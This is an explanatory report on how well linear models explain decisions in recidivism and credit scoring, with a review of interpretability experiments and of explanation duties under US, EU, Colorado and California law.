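In *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022) used the same records to generate 350 logistic models whose loss (the error that training minimises) was within 5 percent of the best model's. In the best model, race ranked second in importance, behind prior record and about level with juvenile record. Across the 350 models, prior and juvenile record were the most important variables. Race had an average importance slightly below zero, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and gender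 and current charge were not significant either. Age ranked last in the best model but had moderate and significant importance overall.

Ning and colleagues conclude that the importance of race in the best model was probably random noise, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In Dong and Rudin's analysis, shuffling race raised the loss by only about 5 percent even in the models that relied on it most, so a 5 percent tolerance may admit models that lose most of the predictive value of race. The features were also crude, and race might partly stand in for the missing detail. Age recorded only whether someone was over 20, which separated 220 people from the other 6,994, and prior record did not distinguish one earlier crime from ten. On the other hand, Ning and colleagues report that the more accurate of the 350 models tended to rely on race less.

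*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) suggests that scales with similar accuracy can differ much more in their reasons than in their predictions. It studies RisCanvi, a tool with 43 features that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 point scales with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two scales gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70 percent. Yet the weights varied widely from scale to scale, so many prisoners would get the same prediction from any of the scales but a different list of reasons.

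A developer can abuse this by picking a model for the explanation it gives. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) examined how much such explanations differ on 28 datasets, using AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically. Among the models whose AUC was close to the best, they measured the share that agreed on at least one top feature. Under a tight tolerance nearly all the AutoGluon models did, while the H2O models disagreed much more. This measure is generous, because it counts models as consistent if they share one leading feature, even when the rest of their lists differ. Part of the gap between the programs may also arise because Woźnica and colleagues ranked features by weights for H2O's neural networks and by shuffling for all AutoGluon models. Their models were mostly nonlinear, but the Catalan scales show that linear ones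 give a developer the same choice.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites evidence that explanations from models that perform almost equally well become more stable as the training set grows. But if two features nearly duplicate each other, even a large dataset may not determine how to divide the weight between them.

### Weights and causes

Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

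Parole data could be misleading in a similar way. Suppose prisons send the prisoners they worry about most to an anger-management course, and the course helps a little. Those who took it may still reoffend more often than those who did not, so the feature "took the course" gets a positive weight. A prisoner who sees it on his list of reasons might conclude that the course made him more dangerous, or that he should refuse the next one. Refusing would lower his risk score even though it would raise his actual risk.

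A feature can also be a result of the outcome the model predicts. Haufe and Wilming's 2024 paper compares changing such a feature to treating a symptom, which changes the patient's measurements but not the disease. A borrower can therefore make the changes listed in a flipset and still default. From a feature's contribution, the affected person can conclude that their score would have been lower with a different value, but not what would have happened in their life.

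### What the remedies fix

Using fewer features makes a model easier to follow, usually with little loss of accuracy on noisy tabular data, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). It also leaves fewer weights to investigate. But a short model can still contain a suppressor, and removing the suppressor makes the predictions less accurate. For example, a man might have five arrests in an area where patrols account for three of them. He has committed two offences, and the woman in the earlier example has committed three. Without the patrols feature, he scores 5 and she scores 3, so the reasons are simpler but the model wrongly ranks him above her.

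Sign constraints forbid weights whose direction experts consider absurd. Singh and Castillo required that more adverse facts never lower the score and that progress in rehabilitation never raises it. This would exclude the rule that rewards convictions and the one that penalises the anger-management course. It doesn't determine the size of the weights, which varied widely across the 78 scales, all of which met the constraint. It also catches only suppressors whose weight has the forbidden sign, so it would miss the brain-research example with the doubled weight, where both weights are positive.

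Regularisation penalises large weights during training, which helps to choose between near-equal rules. In the example of arrests and convictions, a light penalty on the squares of the weights would give arrests a weight of 0.32 and convictions 0.16. A light penalty on their absolute values would give arrests 0.4 and drop convictions. Either choice is stable, but it comes from the penalty and the units of the features rather than from evidence about which feature matters.

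Regularisation only partly corrects the misleading weights that suppressors produce. In a 2013 paper, Haufe and Meinecke simulated brain recordings with a known signal and checked how well the weights matched it. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the absolute-size penalty and 0.76 with the squared one. Replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. In the patrol example, this gives patrols a value of exactly zero, because the score equals offences and patrols are unrelated to offences. But the covariances don't add up to the person's score, so an explanation would need both the weights, to show how the rule works, and the covariances, to show which features go with the outcome.

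Reporting a feature's importance across a range of models counters exaggerated claims about it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting the highest and lowest reliance that any well-performing model places on a feature. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the idea to data in which some causes were not recorded. A regulator can use such a range to judge whether lenders need a certain feature. The range is less useful to a rejected applicant, whose result came from one model.

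Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 scales produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Among prisoners released in 2019, this wrongly flagged 27.8 percent of those who did not return to prison, compared with an average of 43.0 percent for the single scales they had started from. It also missed 31.1 percent of those who did return, up from 17.0 percent. The lowest of several weighted sums is not itself a weighted sum, and two prisoners may get their scores from different scales, so no single table of weights can explain both scores.

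## Whether people understand linear models better

A weight can mislead even someone who knows exactly how the score uses it, as the patrols example showed, and many people may not know that much. An affected person, or a judge reading that person's score, may want to predict the model's output, work out what would change it, notice when it is wrong, or contest the resulting decision. Experimenters commonly measure only the ability to predict the output, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

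### Predicting the output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers in the United States used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used all eight facts or only two (bathrooms and floor area), and whether its weights were visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

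In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, guessed best by a clear margin. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. Every version was linear, so these experiments can't show whether people understand linear models better than nonlinear ones. They do show that a linear model with only eight features can be too much to follow.

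Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 online participants with at least a high school education and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made an effort. Each participant used all three kinds of model, on invented data with two to five unnamed features. For each model, participants worked out its prediction for one case, then its prediction after one feature changed. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on each task and 25 percent of the time on both.

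| | Ran the model correctly | Right after a change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did better at running logistic regression than the network, but the difference could be chance. They did best with the tree, probably because following its branches takes only comparisons. The worksheet for logistic regression also made the task harder than necessary. After multiplying and adding, participants had to convert the total into a probability, although they only needed to check whether it was above 0. A point scale avoids both this step and the decimals, so people might do better with one.

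Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), recruited people closer to the decisions in question. They asked 168 people who worked in schools whether a model would predict that a student would fail, and 168 who worked in real estate whether it would price a house at $645,000 or more. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a linear formula or a decision tree) and one random forest, with or without a SHAP chart. On average, people anticipated the output of the interpretable models about as well as that of the forests, and did relatively badly with the linear formula. In the school group, 41 of the 77 who saw the formula rated it confusing, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the forest without the chart.

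This is weaker evidence against linear models than it seems, because each person predicted only one case per model and everyone had been told which features mattered most overall. A teacher can guess that a model will predict "fail" for a student with poor first-year grades without knowing how the model works. Such guesses work when the model's predictions match common sense. They would fail for the woman whose score rose because she lived in an area without patrols, and people need explanations in cases like hers.

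### Saying what would change it

Linear models should have their clearest advantage when people have to work out the result of a given change to an input, because the effect is one multiplication. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study got this right 62 percent of the time with logistic regression, more often with trees, and no more often than by guessing with a neural network. But a rejected applicant has to find a change that would reverse the decision, which is a different task.

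People could usually name the most important feature from a linear formula. In Bell and colleagues' school group, 72 of 77 people did so with the formula, 87 of 91 with the SHAP chart and 65 of 83 with the tree, where some picked the feature at the top of the diagram. The participants already had a list of features by importance, so the question partly tested whether the display distracted them from it. The most important feature may be one that the person being classified can't change, as Cheon and colleagues found for many loan applicants.

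A correct explanation of what would change a score may be useless to the person who reads it. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight judges from two American states whose districts used the Public Safety Assessment. This tool gives whole-number weights to nine facts about a defendant awaiting trial, such as age and past failures to appear in court, and produces two scores from 1 to 6. A chart then turns the scores into a recommendation about release.

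The judges thought aloud while deciding invented cases. After each decision they saw a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or milder. All eight at first mistook these changes for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, and one asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The last four judges received fuller training, and nearly all of them could explain the list correctly, but they used it no differently.

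Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if the defendant had had a different past. One judge did see a use for the list. This judge would doubt the tool if one small change moved the recommendation a long way.

Applicants have more use for such information, but they can misread a partial list. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that someone who learns only one of three reasons for a refused benefit may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. The paper tested its explanations on language models acting as readers, so its results don't show how often people make this mistake. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who reviewed explanations under European data protection law complained of a similar gap, because one type of explanation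 suggested a change that would alter the result but left unclear what any other change would do.

### Spotting an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a model's weights corrected a bad prediction less than people who could not. They tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1.5 million, which was far too high, because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. In a later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people who saw the two-feature model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's.

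The next two experiments suggest that the weights were not the problem. When 1,000 new participants estimated each price before they saw the model, hiding the weights made no difference to how well they corrected the model. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again did worse than the others without the warning, but about as well with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who were busy with the numbers overlooked the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, participants' own guesses at the model's output may also have pulled their final estimates towards it.

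Visible weights didn't help people decide when to trust the model either. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed that model's predictions. Both groups would have done better by copying the predictions.

A reader can also see an error where there is none. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study objected that a defendant aged 20 or under with no record had scored 2 for the risk of new criminal activity. They think the score probably reflected his age, since young defendants are more often rearrested. The report the judge saw listed his age but not the points it added. With a point scale, a court can answer this objection in one line, but only if it prints the points.

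A reader also has to know what a score means to notice that it is wrong. Partnership on AI warns that people may assume each level of a five-level risk scale covers a fifth of the range, so that level five means a risk above 80 percent. On one federal pretrial tool, only 35 percent of defendants at the highest level missed court or were rearrested before trial. This misreading comes from how the levels are labeled, so it would be just as likely if a neural network had produced the scores.

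### Contesting the decision

None of these experiments had participants challenge a decision about themselves. The nearest evidence comes from *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 30 people in Austria, including job-seekers and staff of the public employment agency or similar institutions, had a score explained to them. The agency had planned to use the score, calculated by logistic regression, to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. A flowchart showed how the model compares a job-seeker called Hannah with a reference group of young men with secondary education, adds up the weighted differences and converts the total into a probability. Ten people read the explanation as text, ten talked it through with the researcher and ten clicked through an interactive version.

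All 30 participants could say whether they found the results fair, but the quality of their arguments varied. People who read the text had the most trouble understanding it. A car mechanic in that group said, "I didn't understand the conversion, I don't know the formula", and called one result fair because it matched his own view. Another mechanic of about the same age, who had talked it through, argued that the model had rated a job-seeker too low and that the employee who accepted the rating might lack experience. A job-seeker who had also talked it through asked whether women automatically got fewer points, challenging the rule itself and not just one result.

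Since everyone saw the same linear model, the differences had to come from the presentation or from the people. The groups were small, and none of the participants listed as job-seeking were given the text version. Participants also could not look back at the explanation while answering, although an applicant with a letter could.

A linear model makes it easier to show that an error in the data changed a decision. Suppose the thirty-year-old in the made-up parole example finds that one of his four arrests belongs to another man with the same name. He can work out by hand that the rule would not have flagged him without that arrest. With a neural network, he would need someone with access to the model to run it again. Slack and colleagues use the example of a defence lawyer checking a client's score to explain why their tasks matter.

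He would also need to see his record, prove the mistake and find someone with the power to change the result. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists having an explanation but no evidence as a separate way a challenge can fail, and says most research concentrates on cases where people don't know the reason at all. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that several common post-hoc explanations are of limited use to someone contesting a decision.

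### From apartments to courts and lenders

The experiments with the most participants least resemble decisions about court and credit. Slack and colleagues used meaningless features so that prior knowledge would not affect the answers, but this also meant that participants could not notice when a weight made no sense. Bell and colleagues left out recidivism tools on ethical grounds. Studies set in the justice system may still rely on online participants. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked 48 of them to make parole decisions, with explanations simulated by a random number generator.

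Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the true price of each practice apartment straight away. Judges may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right, and they never learn what a detained defendant would have done. *Man and machine* (2026) criticises laboratory studies of risk scores for giving participants immediate feedback and only tidy information that is relevant to risk.

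Field studies avoid these problems, but they measure decisions rather than understanding. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. The judges may have misunderstood it, or understood it and disagreed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) found no other experiment of this kind with full public results.

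Defendants and borrowers probably also find it hard to follow many weights, since they may have less schooling than Slack and colleagues' participants and much more to worry about. In Austria, people with less education forgot more of the explanation and could not always apply it. The failure to notice odd cases may apply less to judges, since those in Yacoby and colleagues' study said they scanned the record for unusual entries.

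Participants in these experiments who did well with a linear model could see its weights, while a rejected credit applicant in the United States usually gets a short list of reasons without weights or contributions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) comes closer to the applicant's position. Its participants see a chart of what affected the score of Emily, whose application for a higher credit limit the system declined. For later applicants, they must judge whether such a chart holds enough information to answer questions about the result. Unless the lender publishes the weights, a borrower can't predict the output or check how the score was added up, however simple the model is.

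## What the law requires lenders and other decision-makers to explain

When an American lender refuses someone credit, federal law requires it to state the main reasons, but not to reveal any model weights. Other laws require explanations from employers, landlords and public bodies as well as lenders. The table lists the main ones that apply outside criminal justice. None of them requires a particular type of model.

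| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | What they must explain | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lenders, to people they refuse credit or give worse terms | The specific main reasons | In force |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Anyone who uses a credit report against a person | That they used the report, plus any credit score they relied on and the key factors that lowered it | In force |
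| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Whoever makes a fully automated decision with serious effects, to the person concerned | The logic involved and the consequences | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders that assess consumers with automated processing, to consumers who ask | The assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision | National laws due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
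| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, to people who think a decision has harmed them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Companies whose automated tools influence decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or benefits | The decision, the tool's role, and how to see and correct the data | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

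### What an American lender must tell a rejected applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a person a written statement of specific reasons, or explain how to get one, when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms of an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not allow the lender to just cite its internal policies or write that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score.

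Congress added this duty in 1976. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants would use the reasons to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, the reasons a lender gives must match the factors it actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out a main one. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

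### One refusal, from score to reasons

In an invented example, a lender scores car loan applicants on a point scale and accepts anyone with at least 70 points. To find the reasons for rejecting an applicant who gets 52, the lender can compare her points on each feature with the average among applicants who just passed or among all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

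| Feature | Her points | Most possible | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 35 | 22 (7 more) | 26 (11 more) |
| Credit limit in use | 10 | 25 | 16 (6 more) | 18 (8 more) |
| Time at current address | 4 | 20 | 12 (8 more) | 11 (7 more) |
| Age of the car | 6 | 12 | 7 (1 more) | 8 (2 more) |
| Length of credit history | 17 | 25 | 15 (2 fewer) | 16 (1 fewer) |
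| Total | 52 | 117 | 72 | 79 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she lost most on time at her address, then on late payments, then on credit use. Compared with all applicants, she lost most on late payments, then on credit use, then on time at her address. Either way, the lender has the same three reasons, which the letter might list as "length of residence", "late payments" and "proportion of credit in use".

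The lender could reasonably leave out the age of the car, which lowered her score by only a point or two. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. If the car's age had lowered her score by many points, the lender would have to disclose it. The official interpretation gives the age of a car as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

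The applicant would not learn from this letter that she missed the pass mark by 18 points, or that late payments were the only feature that could have changed the decision by itself. She would have passed with 72 points if she had had no late payments. The most points possible for her address would have raised her score only to 68, which is still a fail, although one of the two approved methods ranks her address first.

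Her letter may contain a second list. If the lender also relied on a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors may not appear in the lender's own point scale, so this list does not replace the first one. The Act also requires employers, landlords and insurers who act on a credit report to give notice, as the CFPB noted in the Federal Register (2024). The notice duty depends on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a borrower refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record.

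The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score had been high enough and a loan officer had then turned her down, the letter would have to give the officer's reasons. A lender that rejects everyone with a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

### Two circulars on complex algorithms

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB considered lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It said that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever the technology, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A lender therefore could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

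Under the 2023 circular, a lender may not choose the closest reason from the checklists in Regulation B's sample letters when the real reason isn't listed. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, for example, the lender could not write that their income was too low.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) of 12 May 2025. It gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding guidance. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed both circulars as withdrawn when it was last updated in April 2026.

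Lenders must still give reasons after the CFPB withdrew its guidance, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not dispute the content of the documents it withdrew. A lender that said its model was too complex to explain would still have to explain how its stated reasons accurately describe the factors it scored.

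Enforcement has changed more than the law. The CFPB announced that it would not give priority to cases against lenders who depart from the withdrawn guidance, so more enforcement falls to other regulators and to borrowers who sue. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil rights and community groups sued over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three other protections in Regulation B, which concern discrimination and access to credit rather than notices. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which the site checked in August 2026, still contained the sample denial letters.

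### What the EU's highest court counts as an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, for instance because a contract requires one, the person can usually ask for human review, give their own view and challenge the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this entitled people to an explanation of their own result or only to a general description. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) notes that the only explicit mention of explaining a decision is in the GDPR's preamble.

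In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused an applicant a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the features and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender would have been unable to give one.

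The judgment left open how much an agency has to explain. The court's legal adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended that agencies explain both the general weight of the factors and the reasons for the particular result. National courts had often required less. According to Górski, the Amsterdam appeal court ruled that a company need disclose only the weights that apply across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Courts also tended to accept that a company may withhold, as a trade secret, the information needed to recalculate a score.

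The Court of Justice gave a fuller answer in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't, as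 a general rule, exclude disclosure whenever trade secrets are involved.

This judgment undercuts the idea that a lender meets its duty by publishing a linear classifier's weights, because a table of weights is also a formula. A linear model makes it easy to produce the kind of answer the court suggested. The lender in the car-loan example could quickly work out that the applicant would have passed without her late payments. With a nonlinear model, the lender would have to search for changes that would alter the decision, and the advice could reverse at other values, as Cheon and colleagues found in consumer credit records. But software can do the search, and the judgment does not forbid models that need it.

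The EU now has a more specific rule for consumer loans. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed them, and to a review. Górski notes that it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the result. He still finds the wording vague, because "logic" could mean anything from the fact that a lender used AI to a full set of formulas.

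Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions, including hiring and public benefits. People can ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has serious effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. That seems right for consumer loans, though the wording could still cover borrowers outside the directive. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the Act's rules on listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The scope of Article 86 depends on those rules, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

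### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law drops the duties to assess a system's impact and to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and relies mainly on disclosure.

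The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to tell people that it uses an automated tool for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the tool played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but the company has to offer a review only to the extent that is commercially reasonable. A lender that already sends a federal notice doesn't have to send another if the federal one also meets the state's requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as the privacy group EPIC points out, and many industries are exempt.

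The attorney general's rules specify the details. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required the main reasons, the person's score if the decision rested on one, and the data behind it. In one example, a tenant has to pay a higher deposit because a tool rated their likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The car-loan letter would not meet these requirements because it omits the 52 points. But the draft's standard for a specific reason was lenient. It accepted "credit score and length of employment", which doesn't tell the applicant what lowered the credit score.

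The department had adopted final rules by early December. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules extend to decisions about existing loans and define when a company may decline a request for human review.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask about the logic of a tool and how the company used its output. The rules exempt some data that Colorado's law covers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but they don't have to give reasons for the result.

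### Looking for a rule that names linear models

A law could require linear models by permitting no other type, or by setting demands that no other type could meet. None of the texts above permits only linear models. Regulation B's notice rule applies whether a lender uses a point scale, machine learning or a loan officer's judgement. The regulation requires scoring systems that use an applicant's age as a predictor to be empirically derived and statistically sound, but a random forest could meet that condition.

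Two texts do single out simple methods, but they exempt them from the duty to explain. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system list linear and logistic regression among long-established methods that can fall outside the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, and it is unclear how far they help a lender that fits a logistic regression to past loans. Colorado's law excludes calculators, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A clerk who adds up a point scale by hand might therefore fall outside the law, while a company that runs the same scale automatically probably would not.

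Colorado's law also lets a company withhold model weights and other trade secrets from an employee who reviews a contested decision, but the employee must be able to learn the principal factors behind the output. The legislature evidently thought the employee could review the decision properly without seeing the weights.

Lenders already use nonlinear models, and Nair and colleagues showed how to derive reasons for decisions from them. The 2022 circular came closest to prohibiting such models, since it barred any algorithm if the lender could not accurately identify the reasons for its decisions. But it would still have allowed a nonlinear model with sound reasons, and would have ruled out a linear model built on features that nobody at the bank could describe.

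### Why lenders still lean towards linear models

Models that score each feature separately appeal to lenders partly because of how the rules are worded. The CFPB's two approved methods both start from the applicant's "score" on each factor. A point scale has such scores, as the car-loan table shows, and so does any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, even if the effect follows a curve. Boosted trees that combine features have no such scores, so the lender has to construct them, usually with Shapley values, and then defend the method as substantially similar to an approved one.

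Having to defend an explanation is a legal risk. A lender that uses a linear model only has to justify its choice of reference, because the arithmetic after that is exact, while one that uses a nonlinear model must also justify the approximation used to explain its decisions. A lender may decide that a small gain in accuracy isn't worth a dispute with an examiner or a borrower's lawyer.

Colorado's draft rules worked the same way. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that if a vendor can't produce the main reasons behind an individual result, employers won't be able to use its tool for decisions in the state. That puts pressure on vendors to build tools whose results they can break down, and a weighted sum is the easiest kind to break down.

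The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk also asked banks to document their models, have independent staff challenge them, and compare predictions with outcomes. The guidance covered all quantitative models, but each of these tasks takes longer for a model with thousands of branches than for one with fifteen weights. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that state examiners have since described how they may assess banks' use of AI.

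Habit also affects which models banks choose. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, partly because staff find them easy to work with, and he says this matches his own experience. The same research found that banks value interpretability mainly for improving their models and supporting their developers. So a bank's preference for linear models is weak evidence that its customers get better explanations.

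### Explaining the score or justifying the decision

Górski's main objection is that this debate is about the wrong thing. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a report of how their neurons fired or their mind wandered during the hearing. He argues that an account of how a model turned data into a score is like the report of the neurons, whether the model is a logistic regression or a neural network. Weights and formulas are of no use to a borrower in either case.

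He compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish court may consult an expert, but it can't justify a ruling merely by noting what the expert concluded. A bank that buys a score from an agency should likewise have to defend its refusal using the facts, the contract and lending rules. In their guidelines on Article 22, the data protection authorities similarly ask a company to explain which categories of data it used, why it considers them relevant, how it built the profile and how the profile affected the decision.

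The reason given in the car-loan letter, "length of residence", is accurate, but it does not explain why a lender should hold a recent move against someone. American law does not require the lender to explain that. In the EU, the applicant could argue that the lender should not use her address history at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive limits assessments to relevant and proportionate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. To answer her, the lender would need evidence that length of residence predicts repayment and a reason why using it is proportionate. The feature's weight provides neither, and a suppressor could have a large weight without being a useful predictor of repayment by itself.

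The weakness of a justification is that someone can write it after the decision. A bank could defend a refusal persuasively by citing late payments when the score had depended on something else, such as a wrong entry in the applicant's file. The Wisconsin court that accepted Loomis's secret risk score did so partly because the judge had separate grounds for the sentence. The American rule guards against invented reasons by requiring lenders to state factors they actually scored, which also gives regulators something to test. The Federal Reserve recently warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. That warning is hard to act on unless lenders have to reveal when they used those records.

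Górski reads the right to an explanation broadly, as covering both the technical account and the legal justification. In the car-loan case, the borrower would then learn that her late payments and recent move led to the refusal, and the bank would have to justify counting them. A linear model makes the technical account easier to get right, but the bank would have to give the same justification for a neural network that used the same features.

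## How explanation demands shaped recidivism tools

Point scales for prisoners are much older than the laws on explaining credit decisions. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 facts, including type of offence, work record and marital status, and gave each man one point for each fact that placed him in a group with fewer parole violations than average. At one of the prisons, 1.5 percent of the men with 16 points or more had broken parole, compared with 76 percent of those with fewer than five.

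Burgess's score is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1, so a clerk could calculate it by hand. The simple arithmetic did not make every point a good reason for the prediction. One of the 21 facts was the man's "social type", with labels such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. A prisoner could understand how his score was added up without learning why someone had called him a ne'er-do-well.

### From equal points to rounded weights

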